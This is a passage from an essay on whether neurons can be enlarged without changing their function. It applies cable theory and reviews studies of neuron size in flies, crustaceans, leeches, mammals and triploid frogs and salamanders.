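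A longer dendrite has more membrane, which leaks more current, but it also has room for more synapses, which supply more current. In the models in *A general homeostatic principle following lesion induced dendritic remodeling* (2016), the leak and the synaptic current both grew in proportion to length, so they cancelled out. Bird, Jedlicka and Cuntz (2021), in *Dendritic normalisation improves learning in sparsely connected artificial neural networks*, note that the cancellation is exact for a uniform cable with a passive membrane and approximate for more realistic dendrites.

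This supports step 1, but the result is about length, and an enlarged neuron is also wider. Bird and colleagues' formula can be extended to cover width. It says that a synapse's average effect on the voltage at the cell body equals the current it injects divided by the total leak of the dendrite. Isometric scaling multiplies the leak by k², so the enlarged neuron needs k² times as much synaptic current. Since the argument keeps the wiring diagram fixed, this current must come from the neuron's existing synapses. If each synapse grows to k² times its original area and keeps the same density of receptors, its average effect is exactly the same as before.

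Enlargement also shifts influence from far synapses to near ones, which the average doesn't show. In the 500 µm dendrite, a synapse next to the cell body has 8% more effect than the average synapse, and one at the tip has 4% less. After doubling, these figures are 16% more and 8% less, and after a tenfold enlargement they are 72% more and 32% less. Two sets of inputs that once had nearly the same effect now have quite different effects, depending on where they land.

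So the enlarged neuron can keep its overall firing rate and still have a different function by Robinson's definition. Similarly, in simulations by Cuntz and colleagues, spiking models fired at largely the same rate whatever the shape of their dendrites, but the precise timing of the spikes depended on the shape. Stöber, Batulin and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction between rates and patterns in their review *Degeneracy in epilepsy*. They add that rates stay constant when synaptic input is spread over the dendrites. When an experimenter injects current at the cell body, the size of the dendrites makes a large difference to the firing rate.

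Van Elburg and van Ooyen (2010), in *Impact of Dendritic Size and Dendritic Topology on Burst Firing*, show how much a neuron's firing pattern can change. They modelled a pyramidal cell (a common type of neuron in the cerebral cortex) from a cat's visual cortex. This cell fires in bursts, tight clusters of spikes separated by longer pauses. After a spike, the cell body's voltage drops while the dendrites' voltage is still raised, so current flows back from the dendrites and can set off another spike. In the simulation, they multiplied the length of every segment of the cell's main dendritic tree by the same factor and kept the total input constant.

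The cell fired in bursts only when its dendritic tree was within a certain range of sizes. Stretching or shrinking the tree could switch the cell to steady firing, whether the input came through synapses or an electrode at the cell body. Rearranging the branches without changing their total length could also cause this switch. Van Elburg and van Ooyen trace the effect to the average electrotonic distance between the cell body and the tips of the tree, which was 0.74 in the original cell.

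The experiment stretched the dendrites without widening them, so it isn't quite isometric scaling. By the √k rule, doubling the size of the whole cell would raise the average distance from 0.74 to 1.05, the same increase as stretching the dendrites by 41%. A tenfold enlargement would raise it to 2.3. Whether a particular cell stops bursting depends on how close it already is to the edge of the range in which it bursts.

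Bursts can strengthen synapses more effectively than single spikes, and some synapses transmit bursts more reliably. An enlarged neuron that switched from bursts to steady firing would therefore affect both the signals its neighbours received and the learning at its synapses with them.

### Repairing the enlarged neuron

The thought experiment stipulates that the neurons still do their jobs, so its defender can adjust them as well as enlarge them. An obvious adjustment is to make the fibres even wider. If width grows as the square of length, the length constant grows in proportion to length and L stays the same. Olsen and colleagues prove that this iso-electrotonic scaling leaves the spread of voltage unchanged within a neuron of any shape. Synapses have the same effect as before if their total conductance (the ease with which they pass current) grows in proportion to the area of the dendrites.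 Delays in unmyelinated axons also stay the same, because an axon that is k times longer is k² times wider and so conducts signals k times faster.

But iso-electrotonic neurons take up a lot of room. If a fibre's length grows by a factor of k and its width by k², its volume grows by k⁵. Doubling a dendrite's length therefore multiplies its volume by 32, but a brain that is twice as long in every direction has only eight times the space, so the repaired dendrites wouldn't fit.

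Larger factors produce absurd shapes. When k = 500, the dendrite that was 1 µm wide and 500 µm long becomes 25 cm wide and 25 cm long. When k = 1,000, it becomes a disc 1 m wide and 0.5 m long. Cable theory no longer applies to the disc, because the theory assumes a fibre many times longer than it is wide.

Another option is to keep the isometric shape and change the membrane. Making R<sub>m</sub> k times larger, for example by removing channels through which current leaks, also restores the original electrotonic length, but it makes the time constant k times longer. The example dendrite has a time constant of about 20 ms, given the usual membrane capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre. At k = 2 this becomes 40 ms, and at k = 1,000 it becomes 20 seconds. Signals that used to fade before the next ones arrived would overlap and add together.

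Changing the fluid works much better. If R<sub>i</sub> becomes k times smaller, the length constant grows by the full factor of k and the time constant stays the same. Every term in the cable equation returns to its old value, including the terms for channels that open and close. If synaptic currents are also scaled to match the membrane area, the enlarged neuron has the same voltage as the original at every corresponding point and moment, so Step 1 is true for voltages as well as for spikes.

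This looks feasible for the doubled neuron, at least physically. Halving R<sub>i</sub> from 100 to 50 Ω·cm stays within the range modellers already use. To do this, the builder could roughly double the salt concentrations inside and outside the cell, which would preserve the concentration ratios that drive ions across the membrane. Each channel would then pass more current, so the cell would need fewer channels. Its proteins would also have to tolerate the extra salt.

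The repair doesn't work for neurons much larger than that. Sea water has a resistivity of about 20 Ω·cm, and a saturated solution of table salt about 4. If the cytoplasm starts at 100 Ω·cm, replacing it with saturated brine allows an enlargement of about 25 times, which falls between the fourth and fifth of the 26 doublings needed to reach Hofstadter's Earth-sized brain. Ordinary cell proteins wouldn't work in brine that concentrated. A thousandfold enlargement requires 0.1 Ω·cm, a lower resistivity than even battery acid has. Metals conduct well enough, but they carry current as electrons, while ion channels pass ions. The builder would have to run wire through the neuron and add something at its surface to convert between the two.

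A defender who only cares about spikes has more options. The builder could add channels that boost signals along the dendrites, wrap bare axons in myelin, and strengthen distant synapses. Stöber and colleagues describe a mechanism of this last kind, synaptic democracy, which gives synapses the same effect on the cell body wherever they are. The builder would also need to adjust the axon initial segment, where spikes begin. According to *Theoretical relation between axon initial segment geometry and excitability* (2020), the threshold for a spike stays constant if the segment's length and its distance from the cell body grow as the square root of the axon's diameter. Isometric scaling multiplies both by k instead, which the formula implies would lower the threshold. The enlarged neuron would then spike too easily in response to a given signal at the axon, but signals from the tips of its dendrites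 would be too weak when they arrived, and these two errors might not cancel.

Model neurons can sometimes make such repairs themselves. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues gave theirs a feedback rule in which the average calcium level inside the cell controls the production of every type of channel. The rule doesn't require any measurement of the cell's size. They tested it on 635 bursting models with different mixtures of channels. In about 80% of the stable states the rule could reach, burst timing was within 20% of the target. When the researchers disturbed only some types of channel, the rule worked poorly and sometimes made the disruption worse.

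These models treat the neuron as a single compartment with one voltage, so they leave out the fading of signals along dendrites, which causes much of the trouble. They also assume that calcium collects in a thin shell under the membrane, and so depends on the cell's surface area. Calcium deeper inside may depend on volume instead. In a doubled neuron, four times the inflow would then spread through eight times the fluid, and the signal would be half as strong. Still, real cells make adjustments of this kind. *Preserving neural function under extreme scaling* (2013) compares a neuron in the blowfly with its smaller counterpart in the fruit fly, and finds that differences in their membranes preserve function that their shapes alone would not.

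### Enlarging the membrane as well

The calculations so far have kept the membrane five nanometres thick. Someone might object that a truly enlarged neuron would have a thicker membrane too. Suppose, then, that the membrane is k times thicker and made of a material with the same resistivity and permittivity as the original.

Thickening the membrane in proportion to the neuron preserves its passive electrical behaviour. A membrane that is k times thicker has k times the resistance per square centimetre and 1/k times the capacitance, so the time constant, R<sub>m</sub>C<sub>m</sub>, doesn't change. In the formula for the length constant, d and R<sub>m</sub> are both k times larger, so λ grows by a factor of k, as the fibre does. Voltages therefore fade by the same proportion as in the original neuron, with the same timing, and the fluid doesn't need to change.

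The problem with enlarging a neuron comes from its molecules. Many ion channels have charged parts, called voltage sensors, that shift when the electric field across the membrane changes. This shift opens the channel during a spike. The field is the voltage divided by the membrane's thickness, so a resting voltage of 70 millivolts across five nanometres gives 14 million volts per metre. In a membrane a thousand times thicker, the same voltage gives 14,000 volts per metre.

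A channel of the normal size would hardly respond to such a weak field. In an ordinary membrane, moving a channel's sensors against the resting voltage takes roughly 30 times the energy of random thermal motion. At k = 10 this falls to about three times, and at k = 1,000 to about 3%, so heat would open and close the channel mostly at random. The channel also couldn't span the membrane to let ions through. A larger switch, whose charges moved across the whole membrane, would be subject to the full 70 millivolts. But no known protein does this across five micrometres, so the builder would have to invent one or use a machine.

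Diffusion is also a problem, because neurotransmitters cross the gap at a synapse by drifting at random. The typical crossing time is x²/2D, where x is the width of the gap and D measures how quickly the molecule spreads. With D at 0.5 square micrometres per millisecond, a reasonable value for a small neurotransmitter, crossing a gap of 20 nanometres takes about 0.4 microseconds. Making the gap k times wider multiplies this time by k². Doubling the gap raises it to 1.6 microseconds, which hardly matters, but at k = 50 the crossing takes a millisecond, as long as a typical spike lasts, and at k = 1,000 it takes 0.4 seconds.

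Chemical signals inside the cell slow down by the same factor. At the same value of D, a molecule takes about a quarter of a millisecond to diffuse from the surface of a 1 µm dendrite to its centre, but about four minutes in a dendrite 1 mm wide. The membrane still charges and discharges in 20 ms, so the giant neuron would keep its electrical timing but lose the chemical timing that its synapses also need.

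The builder can avoid some of these problems by keeping the synaptic gaps at 20 nanometres or by pumping chemicals to where they are needed. But to work, a neuron enlarged a thousandfold would still need wires for its core or artificial switches in its membrane, so it would differ from the original in material as well as size. Anyone who judges that its owner would have the same mind has already accepted both changes. A biological naturalist who accepts the doubled neuron has no reason to accept this one.

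## The same neurons in large and small animals

Related animals often have matching neurons of very different sizes. Some of the clearest examples come from insects, because many insect neurons are so consistent in shape and position that researchers can find the same cell in every member of a species, and sometimes in other species. If two matching cells do the same job, a living neuron can be several times larger and keep its function.

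*Preserving neural function under extreme scaling* compares one such neuron, the HS ("horizontal system") cell, in the blowfly and the fruit fly. A fly has three HS cells on each side of its brain, and they help it steer. Each cell gathers signals from many small motion detectors that cover different parts of the scene. Its voltage rises when the scene moves from front to back and falls when it moves the other way. The size of the voltage change carries the information, more than the timing of spikes does.

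The blowfly is about four times as long as the fruit fly, and its brain has 81 times the volume. Earlier recordings had shown that HS cells in the two species respond to moving scenes in much the same way. To find out how, the researchers combined measurements of the cells in both species with computer models.

| Property | Blowfly | Fruit fly | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body length | 11 mm | 2.6 mm | Measured |
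| Brain volume | 1.22 mm³ | 0.015 mm³ | Measured |
| Average width of dendrites | 1.92 µm | 0.58 µm | Measured |
| Input resistance | 4.95 MΩ | 205 MΩ | Measured |
| Membrane time constant | 2.1 ms | 4.9 ms | Measured |
| Membrane resistance, R<sub>m</sub> | 2,100 Ω·cm² | 8,166 Ω·cm² | Calculated from the time constant |
| Resistivity of the fluid, R<sub>i</sub> | 100 Ω·cm | 400 or 900 Ω·cm | Chosen to fit the model |
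| Total electrotonic length | 23.6 | 21 | Modelled |
| Synaptic conductance for a large moving scene | 250 nS | 5.2 nS | Modelled |

Input resistance is how much a cell's voltage shifts per unit of current. It is about 41 times higher in the fruit fly's cell than in the blowfly's, so the same voltage shift takes about 41 times less current. Size explains only part of this difference. When the researchers gave their model of the fruit fly's cell the same membrane and fluid properties as the blowfly's, its input resistance was about 40 MΩ, eight times the blowfly's value. To reach 205 MΩ, they had to change those properties as well.

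The synapses also have to differ. In the models, a large moving scene shifts the voltage by about 5 millivolts in both cells, but this requires 48 times as much total synaptic conductance in the blowfly's cell. If conductance had grown only in proportion to membrane area, a fourfold enlargement of the cell would have increased it 16 times.

The total electrotonic length of all the branches is nearly the same in the two models. If the blowfly's cell were the fruit fly's enlarged fourfold in the same materials, its total would be twice as high. The study credits the membrane with preserving the cell's electrical behaviour, but its figures suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The length constant depends on the ratio of R<sub>m</sub> to R<sub>i</sub>, which is 21 in the blowfly model and 20.4 in the more realistic of the two fruit fly models, so fibres of equal width have almost equal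 length constants. The blowfly's fluid is four times more conductive than the fruit fly's, which by itself would cancel the effect of a fourfold enlargement, but its membrane is also about four times leakier, which removes this benefit.

A difference in branching probably explains more of the match. The fruit fly's dendrites are more complex for their size than the blowfly's, and the extra branches add to their total electrotonic length. This surprised the researchers, because a fruit fly's eye has only about 700 facets and a blowfly's has 4,500, so the fruit fly's HS cells should have fewer inputs to collect. The blowfly's cell has a simpler tree for its size, much stronger synapses and probably more inputs, so it is not an enlarged copy of the fruit fly's.

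Even so, the two models do the same job. Moving striped patterns make the voltage ripple in the dendrites of both cells, and the ripples disappear by the base of the dendritic tree. Their timing matches less closely, because the fruit fly's membrane takes more than twice as long to charge and its signals have slightly different delays.

Some of the measured differences may come from the methods. The blowfly recordings came from the axon and used sharp electrodes, which can make a cell leakier, while the fruit fly recordings came from the cell body and used a gentler type of electrode. The model reproduced the fruit fly's average input resistance only with a fluid resistivity of 900 Ω·cm, well above the usual range for invertebrates. The evidence that the responses to moving scenes are similar is stronger than the evidence for the explanation of that similarity.

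### Neurons that keep working as they grow

A growing animal is closer to the thought experiment than a pair of species, because it keeps many of the same neurons while they get larger. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues list several cases in which neurons seem to keep their function as they grow. One locust neuron is about as sensitive to wind in newly hatched insects as in adults, although it more than triples in size. A neuron that helps to control breathing in a pond snail keeps the same resting voltage and spike height while it doubles in size. In lobsters, the neurons that drive part of the stomach fire in coordinated bursts, and their rhythm in juveniles is indistinguishable from the rhythm in adults, whose neurons are many times larger.

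De-La-Rosa Tovar, Mishra and De-Miguel (2016), in *On the Basis of Synaptic Integration Constancy during Growth*, studied how one circuit in the leech does this. Each of the leech's nerve clusters contains a pair of large Retzius neurons, which release serotonin. An electrical synapse joins the two cells, so current can pass directly between them. The researchers recorded from nine pairs, with cell bodies between 21 and 75 µm wide.

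A single synaptic signal raised the voltage by 0.36 to 0.7 millivolts. The amount depended on how much current leaked into the neighbouring neuron, and hardly at all on the size of the cell. In two pairs with nearly the same coupling, the signals were 0.45 millivolts in a 22 µm cell and 0.43 millivolts in a 33 µm cell. Firing rates showed no trend with cell size either, although nine pairs are too few to rule out a small one.

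The explanation comes from a model that the researchers fitted to their recordings, in which the resistance of the dendrites' membrane rises as the cell grows, perhaps because fewer channels are open in each patch. The higher resistance should also make the membrane respond more slowly, but that would be hard to detect here because the huge cell body dominates the recordings. The compensation also seems incomplete, since the electrotonic length of the dendrites still rises until the cell body is about 50 µm wide. The researchers also assumed that the dendrites grow in proportion to the cell body, instead of measuring them in each cell.

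The cells' background activity stays constant, but that is only part of what they do. De-La-Rosa Tovar and colleagues mention that serotonin does not modulate Retzius neurons from small leeches. A circuit can keep its basic rhythm throughout life and still gain other abilities as the animal matures.

As a cricket develops, the dendrites of one of its giant neurons widen faster than they lengthen. This growth is close to iso-electrotonic scaling, so Olsen and colleagues' proof implies that voltages should spread through the cell as before, without any change in the membrane's properties.

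### Growth that changes what a neuron does

Each segment of a crayfish's abdomen has a pair of giant neurons that trigger a tail flip to escape. Edwards (1994), in *Changes in Synaptic Integration During the Growth of the Lateral Giant-Neuron*, compared these neurons in animals 1 to 2.4 cm long and animals 9 to 11.2 cm long. The cell keeps roughly the same proportions as it grows, so it is a natural example of nearly isometric scaling.

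Stimulating the sensory nerves sends two waves of input to the giant neuron. Touch-sensitive neurons produce a fast, reliable wave directly, and other neurons relay a slower wave that weakens when the stimulation is repeated. The two waves fade by similar amounts on their way through the dendrites in small crayfish, but in large crayfish the fast wave fades much more than the slow one and loses its sharp shape.

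The measurements suggest why. The large cell's main dendrite is 2.8 times longer and 3.6 times wider, and its time constant is 2.4 times longer (20.9 ms against 8.6 ms). If the membrane's capacitance is the same, R<sub>m</sub> must also be 2.4 times higher. The length constant is then greater by a factor of √(3.6 × 2.4), or about 2.9, which nearly matches the increase in the dendrite's length. Steady voltages should therefore reach the far end as well as they do in the small cell, and in Edwards's model they do. But the slower membrane does little to help brief signals, so these weaken more along the dendrite of the larger crayfish neuron.

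This disadvantage seems to affect behaviour. Edwards, Fricke and colleagues (1994), in *The onset of response habituation during the growth of the lateral giant*, found that in crayfish under 2 cm long, the fast wave fires the giant neuron and keeps doing so when the stimulus is repeated. In crayfish between 2 and 3 cm, the slow wave fires the neuron more readily than the fast one, and repeating the stimulus once a second makes the response die away. At about the same stage, crayfish begin to habituate, which means they stop flipping their tails at repeated harmless touches. A strong enough stimulus can still fire the neuron through the fast wave.

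The link to behaviour is a correlation, and habituation may well be useful to an animal that has grown too large for some of its predators. But the case shows that a neuron can grow in nearly constant proportions, adjust its membrane, and still have a different function by Robinson's definition, because the same two waves of input now produce a spike at a different time or no spike.

A pair of giant neurons in the sea slug *Aplysia* changes even more. In juveniles, the electrical synapse between them is so effective that they often fire together. As their axons grow, more of the current leaks away, and in adults the two neurons fire independently. The synapse becomes more conductive during growth, but not enough to make up for the leak.

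Whether function seems to survive can also depend on how you test it. Pulver, Bucher and colleagues, in *Constant amplitude of postsynaptic responses for single presynaptic action potentials*, studied a muscle in the lobster's stomach as the animal's body size increased more than twentyfold. The muscle's response to a single spike stayed constant, but its response to a burst of spikes did not. Since the neurons in this circuit normally fire in bursts, testing with single spikes overstates how well function is preserved. The neurons may keep the same rhythm as the lobster grows, but that rhythm doesn't affect the muscle in quite the same way.

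### Cortical neurons from shrews to humans

Most people imagine a human brain in the thought experiment, and other mammals are closer to that than flies and leeches are. In 2021, Lou Beaulieu-Laroche, Mark Harnett and their colleagues published a comparison of neurons in ten mammals. They recorded from pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cerebral cortex, in species from the Etruscan shrew to the macaque and the human, according to MIT News' *Study finds a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals*. Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, put the range of brain sizes at 14,000-fold.

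In nine of the ten species, larger neurons had more ion channels in each patch of membrane. The study covered two types of potassium channel and the HCN channel. A rabbit's cortex has fewer, larger neurons per cubic millimetre than a shrew's, and so less membrane, but each patch of membrane has more channels. These effects cancel, so a cubic millimetre of cortex contains about the same number of channels in each of the nine species. Harnett suggests that this keeps the amount of energy the channels use constant for a given volume of cortex.

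The rule looks more like a limit on energy use than a way to stop signals from fading. In a neuron enlarged k times, the membrane area per unit of volume falls by a factor of k, so the rule requires k times as many channels per unit of membrane area. If all the channels that let current leak out followed the rule, R<sub>m</sub> would be k times lower, which would cancel the benefit of the extra width in the formula for the length constant. The dendrite would be k times longer with the same length constant, so its electrotonic length would grow as k, which is worse than the √k of ordinary isometric scaling. Other channels also affect R<sub>m</sub>, so real neurons may not follow this calculation closely.

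Human neurons are an exception to this rule. Bushart and Shakkottai (2022) review the same comparison in *Vulnerability of Human Cerebellar Neurons to Degeneration in Ataxia-Causing Channelopathies*. They explain that human layer 5 cells are about four times larger than those of mice, but that equal areas of human and mouse membrane pass about the same current. The density of these channels in human neurons is therefore about a quarter of what the trend in other species predicts.

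The human cell's membrane has a similar density of channels to the mouse cell's, so in this one respect it resembles an isometrically enlarged mouse cell. According to cable theory, such a cell should pass signals along its dendrites less effectively. In *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018) recorded directly from human and rat dendrites. They found that the longer human dendrites are more electrically compartmentalised, meaning their parts are more isolated from one another, and that this alters how the neuron turns its inputs into outputs. The larger neurons here also function differently, perhaps usefully. Werbos and Wack argue that isolated branches let one human neuron do work that would take several neurons in another species, though their wider theory of intelligence is speculative.

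The human samples came from people with epilepsy who were having brain surgery. This could have distorted the results, but Bushart and Shakkottai regard such tissue as generally representative of healthy cortex.

Other reviewers place more weight on what mammals have in common. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, finds that the main types of pyramidal neuron have highly consistent electrical properties across marsupials and placental mammals, and that their brains produce very similar rhythms. The two findings are compatible because neurons of the same type, with similar spikes and similar roles in their circuits, can still respond differently to a given pattern of inputs.

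### Human neurons as enlarged mouse neurons

If human neurons were enlarged mouse neurons, comparing the two species would at least isolate the effect of size. In *Of mice and men*, Kanari, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this premise by comparing the shapes of 38 mouse and 235 human pyramidal cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex.

The human dendrites reach about twice as far from the cell body (692 µm against 349 µm) and have about twice the total length. On average they are no thicker, though close to the cell body they are almost twice as wide. If the materials stay the same, extra length without extra width raises a dendrite's electrotonic length more than isometric scaling would. Human cells also have more branches on the upper part of the tree, an average of 54 against 36, and stretching a smaller cell would not add these.

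Kanari and colleagues used an optimisation program to try to scale the mouse's branching patterns into human ones. Neither enlarging the cells evenly nor stretching them unevenly gave an adequate fit. Human neurons have extra branches concentrated around the cell body. Cells from layer 5 and from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, show the same pattern.

The researchers then built model networks to test whether this affects wiring. They placed reconstructed cells at realistic distances and counted a possible connection wherever an axon came within 2 µm of a dendrite. The human network contained about three times as many tightly connected groups as the mouse network, although human neurons are much further apart. When the researchers replaced the human dendrites with stretched mouse dendrites, the network of pyramidal cells again resembled a mouse's.

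These connections were calculated rather than observed, using a model that kept a random selection of the possible contacts. The human axons were incomplete because surgeons and pathologists can't easily supply tissue with whole axons. The result doesn't count against the doubled brain, because its wiring is fixed. But it does mean that a human brain is not a natural example of an enlarged mouse brain, even for a single type of cell.

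### Size and compensation together

In almost all of these cases, something besides size has changed. Blowflies have different synapses and branches from fruit flies, leech dendrites seem to become less leaky, and the cricket's giant neuron grows out of proportion. Step 1 allows a builder to adjust the neurons, and these cases support it by showing that living cells can make such adjustments and keep a recognisable function when they are three or four times larger. But a fourfold enlargement is only two doublings, and animals provide no evidence about the tenth doubling or the twenty-sixth.

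The animals that researchers can study are also a biased sample. If a mutation enlarged an insect's neurons and ruined its steering, the insect would probably die young and leave no descendants to study. Surviving species have evolved ways to compensate for changes in neuron size over millions of years, and a growing leech inherits them. We can therefore infer little from these animals about a brain that someone enlarges suddenly.

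"Function" also usually has a fairly loose meaning in this work. The leech researchers recorded spontaneous activity, and the fly models matched overall responses to a moving scene. The crayfish and lobster results show that more specific tests can reveal differences.

None of these studies measured experience, so they bear on step 1 but not on step 2. We can't tell from recordings of HS cells whether a blowfly and a fruit fly feel the same thing when the world moves past them, if they feel anything. Humans can report what they experience, and Mahon notes that adult human brains weigh anything from 1,100 to 1,800 g without any apparent difference in intellectual ability. But a brain's weight doesn't show whether it has larger neurons or more of them. Growth in childhood isn't much help either, because the brain's wiring and the child's mind both change as the brain expands from about 400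 cm³ at birth to its adult size by the age of five or six.

A cleaner test would enlarge the neurons of an animal whose ancestors never had to adapt to larger ones. This happens in triploid tadpoles, whose extra set of chromosomes makes their cells bigger.

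## Experiments that make neurons larger

When a sperm enters a frog's egg, the egg still has two sets of the mother's chromosomes. Normally it then pushes one set out in a tiny packet called a polar body, so the embryo has one set from each parent. Chilling the egg at the right moment blocks this step, and the embryo keeps all three sets, which makes it triploid. In *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) put half of each clutch of eggs from the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, in an ice bath for 15 minutes, starting 13 minutes after fertilisation. The other half developed into ordinary siblings with two sets of chromosomes (diploids). The triploids developed at a similar rate and grew into normal-looking frogs.

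Biologists only partly understand why extra chromosomes make cells bigger. *Triploidy in zebrafish larvae* (van de Pol, Flik and Verberk, 2020) explains that a larger genome needs a larger nucleus. Cells keep a roughly constant ratio between the nucleus and the rest of the cell, so the rest of the cell grows too, but the mechanism is unclear. *Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster* gives a simpler reason, that more chromosomes should make more protein.

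Cold shock enlarges neurons within a single generation, so the triploids have had no time to evolve adaptations to the change. However, *X. laevis* descends from an ancient hybrid whose genome doubled, so the species has presumably already adapted to larger cells once. Liu and colleagues saw similar effects on brain size and shape in a related frog with a smaller genome, but their behavioural results come from *X. laevis*.

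### Longer fibres, but not thicker ones

To measure whole neurons, Liu and colleagues injected DNA for a red fluorescent protein into the tadpoles' brains and used brief electric pulses to move it into a few cells. Three days later they imaged the labelled neurons and reconstructed them in three dimensions. Most of their measurements come from 26 diploid and 17 triploid neurons in the forebrain. The method worked only for smaller neurons whose fibres stayed near the cell body, so the sample leaves out cells that connect distant parts of the brain.

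The triploid neurons had about 1.5 times the volume of the diploid ones, in line with their extra DNA, but their shape was different. The total length of each neuron's fibres (its axon and dendrites together) was nearly double, while the number of branches was almost the same and the fibres were, if anything, slightly thinner. As a result, the triploid neurons had 1.65 times the surface area.

The table compares these neurons with a neuron that grows to 1.5 times its volume without changing shape. Each figure is a multiple of the original value.

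| Property | Same shape, larger | Triploid frog neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1.5 | About 1.5 |
| Surface area | 1.31 | 1.65 |
| Length of fibres | 1.14 | Nearly 2 |
| Width of fibres | 1.14 | About 0.88 (calculated) |
| Electrotonic length | 1.07 | About 2.1 (calculated) |

The calculated figures are original estimates that treat the fibres as uniform tubes. A tube's surface area is proportional to its length times its width, and its volume to its length times its width squared. The fibres' area grew 1.71-fold and their volume about 1.5-fold, so their width must have shrunk to 0.88 times its original value (1.5/1.71) and their length must have grown 1.95-fold. Electrotonic length is proportional to length divided by the square root of width if the membrane and the fluid inside haven't changed, so it grew 2.1-fold.

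By this measure, a triploid neuron differs more from its original than the doubled neuron in the thought experiment does. The doubled neuron has eight times the volume, but its electrotonic length is only 41% greater.

The absolute effect on a tadpole may still be small, because its fibres are short. In a dendrite 100 µm long and 1 µm wide, with the favourable membrane and fluid used in the earlier calculations, 99.5% of a steady voltage reaches the far end. Multiplying the electrotonic length by 2.1 reduces this to about 98%. Thinner fibres or a leakier membrane would lose more. Liu and colleagues didn't record electrically from the neurons, so we don't know whether the membrane had changed to compensate.

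The lengthening is probably not a quirk of this small sample. *Cell Cycle Re-entry in the Nervous System* (Nandakumar, Rozich and Buttitta, 2021) describes an older comparison in which *Xenopus* with four sets of chromosomes (tetraploids) had longer dendrites than diploids, but brains of the same size.

### Fewer neurons in a brain of normal size

The triploid tadpoles had larger neurons, but their brains were only slightly bigger than normal because they contained about a third fewer cells. The forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain kept their usual proportions. Cells died at the normal rate, but fewer than half as many were dividing at any one time. The overall pattern of gene activity was much the same as in diploids, so Liu and colleagues attribute the differences in brain activity and behaviour more to the size and shape of the neurons than to changes in which genes were active.

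Biologists had seen this trade-off in salamanders decades earlier. Fankhauser (1945), in *Maintenance of Normal Structure in Heteroploid Salamander Larvae*, compared newt larvae with one to five sets of chromosomes. Cells with five sets were about five times as large as cells with one, yet all the larvae were nearly normal in size because those with larger cells had fewer of them. Cells also changed shape to fit. In the lens of the eye, for example, large cells flattened, which kept the cell layer about as thick as usual. *Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster* compares a body part to a football field, whose goalposts stay in the same place whether the players are fat or thin.

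This trade-off is the main reason that triploid animals don't settle step 1 of the argument, the claim that neurons can be enlarged without changing their function. In the thought experiment, the enlarged brain keeps every neuron and every connection. A triploid brain has about a third fewer cells, so most of its neurons can't be matched one to one with a sibling's, and some must have different connections. If a triploid behaves differently, the cause could be the size of its neurons, their number, their longer fibres or the different wiring.

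There is at least one exception. Tadpoles have a pair of giant neurons called Mauthner cells, one on each side of the hindbrain, that help trigger escape. Liu and colleagues found one pair in both diploids and triploids, though triploids may still have fewer of the neurons that send signals to these cells.

### A more active brain and a faster startle

Liu and colleagues measured brain activity using a protein called ERK. When a neuron fires, calcium flows in, and the cell then chemically modifies ERK. The team compared 27 diploid and 26 triploid tadpoles that had been swimming undisturbed. The triploids had a larger share of modified ERK in all three main regions of the brain.

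This marker is indirect. The researchers had to kill each tadpole and preserve its brain, so they got a single snapshot and could not see when any neuron spiked. The marker may also exaggerate the difference. Triploid neurons have about 10% more membrane for their volume, so the same amount of firing could let in more calcium relative to the cell's size. Recording from the neurons directly would show whether they fire more.

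For the swimming test, the researchers placed six diploids and six triploids in side-by-side arenas, gave them a brief, strong vibration and filmed them for two minutes. The triploids swam faster than their diploid siblings in the first second but more slowly in the last minute. At five to seven days old, fewer triploids than diploids swam for the whole recording. Weak muscles are unlikely to explain the triploids' slower swimming, because they started fast.

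Repeated vibration raised the activity marker in diploid brains, but the smaller rise in triploids was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that the triploid brain may do less to inhibit the escape response. That's possible, but they tested only seven or eight brains in each group, so they could easily have missed a real rise in triploids.

Triploid zebrafish behave in nearly the opposite way. Van de Pol and colleagues tapped the dishes of five-day-old larvae ten times, 20 seconds apart. Of 74 triploids, 21 never startled, compared with 2 of 73 diploids. The triploids that startled at least once responded less and less often as the taps continued, but their top speed was normal when they did respond.

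Van de Pol and colleagues suspect that the triploids were running out of energy. A larger cell of the same shape has less membrane relative to its volume, so it may take in oxygen too slowly for hard exercise. This explanation involves the whole body. *Interacting Effects of Cell Size and Temperature on Gene Expression* cites evidence that fish with extra chromosomes have larger muscle and liver cells, as well as larger brain cells. The explanation doesn't fit the frog neurons that Liu and colleagues measured, which gained membrane faster than volume, but it might still fit the frogs' muscle cells.

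Both studies also used diploid controls from eggs that had not been chilled, so the cold shock itself might account for some of the differences. Van de Pol and colleagues found normal activity in a gene that responds to heat stress, which makes this somewhat less likely. A stronger control would be a third group of eggs chilled too late to keep the extra chromosomes.

### Salamanders in a maze

Fankhauser ended a description of these animals by calling for research into how well organs with fewer, larger cells work. Ten years later, he and three colleagues published *Effect of Size and Number of Brain Cells on Learning* (1955), a study of newt larvae. One of those colleagues, Vernon, then studied learning and retention in tetraploid salamanders with Butsch (1957). Liu and colleagues cite both studies for the finding that salamanders with extra chromosome sets did worse at learning water mazes.

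Trouble with swimming or with sensing where it is going could also explain an animal's slower performance in a water maze, which depends on both as well as on learning. Triploid frogs cruise slowly, and Liu and colleagues mention another study in which salamanders with extra chromosomes walked shorter distances on a treadmill.

Eyesight is another possibility. In a 40-day-old larva with five sets of chromosomes, Fankhauser found only two rows of cells in the retina's ganglion layer, which sends signals to the brain. A diploid of the same age had three or four. The nuclei of the light-sensitive cells were also much wider, so the eye probably had room for fewer of these cells and formed a coarser image. Triploids showed similar but milder changes.

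If the salamanders did learn more slowly, the cause could have been that their neurons were larger or that they had fewer of them. The 1955 paper's title mentions both, and comparing diploids with triploids can't separate the two.

Liu and colleagues looked for a difference in learning by repeating the vibration seven times in a session, with three minutes of rest after each recording. But the startle and cruising speeds of both groups stayed the same throughout. This is weak evidence that triploids learn normally, because the diploids didn't show any learning either. Liu and colleagues suggest that a deficit might appear in other species or tasks.

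### An experiment with the same number of neurons

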